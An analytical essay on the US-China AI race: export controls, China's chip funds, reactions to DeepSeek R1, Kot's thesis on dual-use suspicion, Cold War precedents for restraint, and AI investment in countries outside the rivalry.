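American analysts quickly read the plan as a challenge. By November 2017, Kania (2017) had published *Battlefield Singularity*, a detailed study of Chinese thinking about military AI. The next year Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, promised more than $2 billion over several years for new AI research. President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in February 2019. The order provided no new money, but a year later the White House proposed doubling civilian spending on AI research within two years, from about $1 billion.

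Some of this began before the plan. Project Maven started in April 2017, and some analysts trace the competition back to the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy from about 2014 to counter Russian and Chinese military gains with technology. In August 2018 Congress gave the government more power to block foreign investments, but politicians were already debating Chinese stakes in Silicon Valley start-ups when the plan appeared. The plan gave officials who already worried about China a Chinese government document to cite.

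They also cited it in private. In May 2019 the commission prepared internal slides about China's technology industry that listed Chinese advantages such as strong government support for companies. A privacy group later obtained the slides through a records request.

Actual Chinese investment was a much weaker reason for alarm. Financing for Chinese AI companies fell by about a third in 2019, just before the White House proposed to double its own research spending. American officials were therefore responding to China's stated goals and to what they expected it to do later. The spending they proposed was tiny compared with what American companies were investing.

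### Chip controls and Chinese chip money

The export controls of 7 October 2022 are the clearest American response to China. They required companies to get a licence before selling China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips, and officials would usually refuse. Neither bureaucratic routine nor technical progress would lead a government to stop its own companies from selling their best products. Three weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes this "Sullivan doctrine" as trying to stay several generations ahead.

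Biden's officials seem to have talked about China even more in private than in public. When a reporter asked Sullivan on 13 January 2025 to name the greatest threat to national security, he chose AI itself over China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). Five days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior team had come back to China. It described each move as "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch" and gave this as the reason for the export controls.

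This is unusually direct evidence of motive, and it counts against the suspicion that officials mention China only to sell a policy to voters. But Axios was summarising unnamed people, and officials also use background conversations to influence the press. The policy it explains also restricted Chinese purchases and did not directly add to American AI investment.

Most of the increase in the third phase of China's national chip fund fits an earlier trend, so it is weaker evidence of a response to the United States than it first appears. The first two phases date from 2014 and 2019, and the third followed after another five years, in 2024. The second phase, at RMB 204 billion, was 47 per cent larger than the first. Another 47 per cent increase would have produced about RMB 300 billion. The third phase had RMB 344 billion, 69 per cent more than the second, which is only RMB 44 billion above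 the trend. That trend may already include a reaction, since the second phase followed American penalties against the Chinese telecom companies ZTE and Huawei.

Timing can also make a policy look like a response when it may not be one. In January 2025 China registered a RMB 60 billion AI investment fund within days of new American chip restrictions. Such a fund takes more than a few days to set up, so the restrictions could have caused it only if Chinese officials had expected them.

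Purchases of chip-making equipment show a stronger response. The figures below come from SEMI, the industry's trade association.

| Spending on chip-making equipment | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $28.3 billion | $36.6 billion | $49.6 billion |
| Rest of the world | $79.3 billion | $69.7 billion | $67.5 billion |

Spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose by 75 per cent in two years, while spending everywhere else fell by 15 per cent. A worldwide technical trend would not produce that difference. Much of the equipment makes ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and China had subsidised such factories for years, but the fear of further restrictions gave chipmakers a good reason to buy early. The Chinese AI companies Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent also bought early, reportedly ordering about $5 billion of Nvidia chips in 2023 before Washington could tighten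 its export rules.

The American controls raised investment in making chips in China, but they also limited what some Chinese companies could spend on using them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that it had never lacked money. Tencent's capital expenditure fell to RMB 13 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and its executives blamed the limited supply of AI chips.

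U.S. export controls had a clearer effect on what China spends money on than on how much it spends. DigiChina's *Forum* points out that the five-year plan of March 2026 was China's first since the controls. It stresses technological self-reliance, but so did the previous plan, in 2021. The controls made that aim urgent and gave private companies a commercial reason to share it.

### DeepSeek and the American reaction

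On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that could compete with leading American ones. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American companies.

The largest American spending plans came before the panic over R1. Microsoft said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate on 21 January, after months of preparation. Meta also published its plan before the panic and kept to it. Google and Amazon gave their forecasts in early February. Google's was $75 billion, while analysts had expected less than $60 billion, so R1 may have raised it. But investors had sold Nvidia's shares because R1 seemed to show that good models needed fewer chips, and Google's executives attributed the forecast to customer demand.

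R1 had more influence on what American companies made. Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward, and within two weeks the company had given free users a reasoning model. In August 2025 OpenAI released language models that anyone could download and modify, which it had not done since 2019. Meta reportedly set up several internal teams to study how DeepSeek had done so well, which suggests its engineers were worried in private as well. These companies were reacting to a rival, but they react to one another in similar ways.

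Some politicians in Washington wanted a race before R1 existed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. After R1, the government tightened chip sales, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models like DeepSeek's. But it did not spend more on research, and in its first budget request after R1, the White House asked for less money for AI research than the year before.

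R1 may have raised spending more in China than in the United States. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least RMB 380 billion (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. It was responding to a boom that DeepSeek, another Hangzhou company, had started. In April Xi told the Politburo that China should "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*.

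### Kot on telling civilian AI from military AI

Most of these episodes involve commercial technology, but a government can still see them as military threats. Chun Hey Brian Kot argues in an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), that a government that has difficulty telling a rival's civilian uses of a technology from its military ones may try to develop the technology faster itself or to hold the rival back.

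Earlier writers mostly attributed the difficulty to the technology itself, since a large language model, for example, can help a bank or an army. Kot adds two features of the country that owns the technology: how far private companies must serve the state, and how closely civilian and military industries work together. These features help explain why Taiwan's advanced chip industry worries Washington much less than China's does.

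The evidence is a history of American export controls. From the Korean War until 1971, Washington embargoed trade with China and assumed that anything China gained would help its army. In the 1980s it wanted a stronger China to balance the Soviet Union, and even sold it some military equipment, so the distinction between civilian and military buyers hardly mattered. It began to matter after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, when Washington stopped arms sales but American companies still wanted Chinese customers. Under a 1996 rule, Chinese civilians could buy computers without a licence that were more than three times as powerful as those the Chinese armed forces could.

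That approach became harder to sustain as Xi promoted "military-civil fusion", a strategy for using civilian technology in the armed forces. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that need special permission to receive American technology. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number listed for helping China's military rose from 132 to 712. Blacklisting companies one at a time still left loopholes, and in October 2022 Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China.

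Kot also considers whether domestic interests explain the competition, since technology companies may push for it to make money, or China hawks may have won the argument in Washington. He finds the evidence about companies mostly anecdotal, and argues that domestic groups might be passing on a real external pressure. To show that they distort policy, one would need to know what a sensible government would do without them. This is fair, but it does not show that the external pressure came first, and the thesis does not test the two explanations against each other.

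The count of blacklisted companies is weaker evidence than it looks. Officials must give a national-security or foreign-policy reason for adding a company, so the stated reasons partly reflect what the law requires. The rise began with the 2019 listing of Huawei, which Kot accepts was also a way to pressure China in trade talks. He also concedes that general hostility towards China could have caused both the suspicion of its companies and the controls.

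The thesis is about restrictions, and Kot says that he did not examine in detail how governments promote their own industries. He suggests that the two countries might race to develop AI for economic reasons even without a military quarrel, as the United States and Japan competed in the 1980s. His theory therefore convincingly explains why Washington stopped trusting Chinese buyers, but it does not explain most AI investment.

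Kot did not study how China sees American companies either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research that partly fills this gap. After AlphaGo, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power, although DeepMind was a London laboratory owned by a private company. Military researchers do not set Chinese policy, but their view suggests that the same suspicion can run in both directions.

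### Does restraint slow a rival?

If each country builds because the other does, a country that holds back should slow its rival. Critics of the action-reaction explanation think the Cold War disproved this. Trachtenberg and colleagues cite Andrew Marshall's 1972 study for the RAND Corporation, which found no spiral in either side's total budgets or strategic forces and no clear, rapid cycle of action and reaction. Supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences had argued that it would remove the Soviet Union's reason to build more missiles. Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet general who worked on arms control, later said the treaty had freed resources for the next generation of missiles with several warheads.

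On the other side of the dispute, an essay in The New York Review of Books from the debate over the 1979 SALT II arms treaty argued that American alarmists had overstated the Soviet threat for twenty years, and that following their advice had contributed to an arms spiral.

The 1970s are an imperfect test of restraint. The United States stopped adding land-based missiles in 1967, but it roughly doubled its strategic warheads in the first half of the 1970s, so a Soviet planner counting warheads would not have seen restraint. The treaty did restrain missile defences, but Detinov's account suggests that the money then went to other weapons, as one would expect if the defence industry could count on keeping its funding.

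Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, compare two later attempts. In July 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a five-month pause in his country's nuclear tests from 6 August, which he would extend if the United States also stopped testing. The pause probably improved relations and helped to revive talks on testing, but the United States did not stop its own tests as Gorbachev wanted.

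President George H. W. Bush had far more success in 1991. On 27 September he announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove others from ships and cancel several new missiles, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*.

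This is the best example of restraint, but many conditions favoured it. The Cold War was ending, and a failed coup in Moscow had made Bush worry about who controlled Soviet weapons. Both governments needed to save money. The American navy already wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships, and the Soviet Union had finished its latest round of modernization. The National Security Archive (2016) adds that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Restraint spread quickly when powerful groups in both countries had their own reasons to accept it.

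Bidgood and Revill conclude that a rival is more likely to reciprocate if both sides are at a similar stage of modernization and if the first step requires a sacrifice and is hard to reverse. AI does not meet the first condition well, because both countries are still expanding quickly. They have managed a less demanding form of mutual restraint, which did not require either to give up any investment. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*.

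### What China did when chip sales loosened

In 2025 the United States eased some of its chip export controls, a partial test of how China responds to restraint. When the Trump administration again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China in July, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security flaws, which it denied, and then discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. After Trump agreed in December to sales of the stronger H200, Chinese customs officials at first held up the chips, according to press reports, before Beijing let some large companies have them. China kept funding its own chip industry.

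Beijing had little reason to see these decisions as restraint. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said on television that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and that it wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Washington had also just reversed itself on the H20, so a Chinese company that relied on Nvidia could lose its supply at any time. The limits on chip-making equipment stayed in place. The episode is therefore poor evidence that real restraint would fail, but a small, reversible concession did not undo China's response to the original controls.

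Chinese companies' capital spending has recently grown much more slowly than that of their American peers. If American companies were mainly trying to stay ahead of China, they could have slowed their own spending as the gap widened.

### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest want the United States to convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them, because a government that feared this might start a war to prevent it. This is a different kind of restraint, since they do not ask the United States to build less.

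A simple promise would achieve little. Suppose an American government that broke it would lose reputation worth 10 units, while an aggressive government would gain 100 units by exploiting a decisive advantage. An aggressive government would then make the promise, wait until it had the advantage and break it. A future president might also want different things from the one who promised, or change once so much power was available.

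Patell and Guest therefore look for promises that a government would be worse off for breaking, and for what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make an attack very difficult or impossible. Their nearer-term options include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI systems, and changing who in the government may use the most powerful systems. Their more speculative options would depend on technology that does not exist yet.

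They admit that none of this would fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain such an advantage and exploit it. A less certain rival might need much less reassurance. If Chinese leaders saw a 10 per cent chance of a decisive American advantage, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would exploit it, the combined risk would be 5 per cent. Measures that cut the chance of exploitation to 20 per cent would lower the combined risk to 2 per cent, which might be too low to justify a war.

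The proposal might also slow the Chinese buildup a little, because a frightened government may, as Patell and Guest note, develop AI recklessly to keep up. But nobody has tried it, and it would not affect the provinces and companies that invest for other reasons.

### AI investment outside the rivalry

Countries outside the rivalry give a rough idea of what governments do without a superpower competitor. Canada and Japan published national AI strategies in March 2017, four months before China. Kot cites an OECD database with more than 1,000 AI policies from 69 countries. Governments around the world evidently decided at about the same time that AI deserved public support.

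Some of them spend a lot for their size. In 2024 Canada promised C$2 billion over five years for AI computing, or about 13 cents a year for every C$1,000 of its GDP. In 2025 the American federal government spent about 8 cents per $1,000 of GDP on research mainly about AI. The two figures cover different kinds of spending, and the American one leaves out most military AI, but they show that a country can support civilian AI on the American scale, relative to its economy, without a rivalry with China.

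Company investment is harder to compare because no other country has a company like Amazon or Alibaba. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private AI investment in France, much of it from the United Arab Emirates and a Canadian investment firm. That is nearly 4 per cent of France's annual output, but the investors will spread it over many years. The four largest American companies spent about 1.4 per cent of American output in 2025 alone.

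The rivalry affects these countries too. Macron presented the French total as his country's answer to Stargate. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes middle powers that invest to avoid falling under the shadow of either the United States or China. If the two leaders had invested less, these countries would have had less to fear and probably less to copy. The comparison supports the view that AI investment would have risen anyway, but it exaggerates how much other countries would have spent without the rivalry.

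### How a reaction becomes a domestic interest

Reactions to a rival and domestic pressures to build can strengthen each other. The Soviet missile force grew in the 1970s largely to keep factories busy, if the Pentagon's later study is right. Its growth still alarmed Washington and led to an American buildup.

A temporary increase in one country can lead to lasting increases in both. Suppose that Chinese cities add 10 units of AI spending because they need growth, and Washington, alarmed, adds 5. The cities later run out of money and cut the 10. Washington would cut its 5 as well if it were only reacting to China, but it keeps them because they now fund an office, a contractor and a data centre, all of which have supporters in Congress. Chinese planners see that the American programme has survived and add 2. Both countries now spend more than they did at the start, although the cities' original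 increase has ended.

DeepSeek's history follows part of this path. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*, decades of support from provincial, city and district governments helped DeepSeek and five other Hangzhou technology firms succeed. Those governments wanted local growth. When DeepSeek released R1, American officials saw it as a Chinese challenge. Kot cites press reports that the company's alleged military links may have prompted the next round of chip restrictions. Those restrictions gave Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips.

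Chinese chip makers then gained their own interest in keeping American chips out. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips that is on the American Entity List, had more than 40 times as much revenue in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier. If American chips became freely available again, Cambricon and Huawei would lose customers, and the local governments that back such companies would lose jobs and tax revenue. The companies and local governments now have good reason to tell Beijing that American suppliers cannot be trusted, even if Washington changes its policy.
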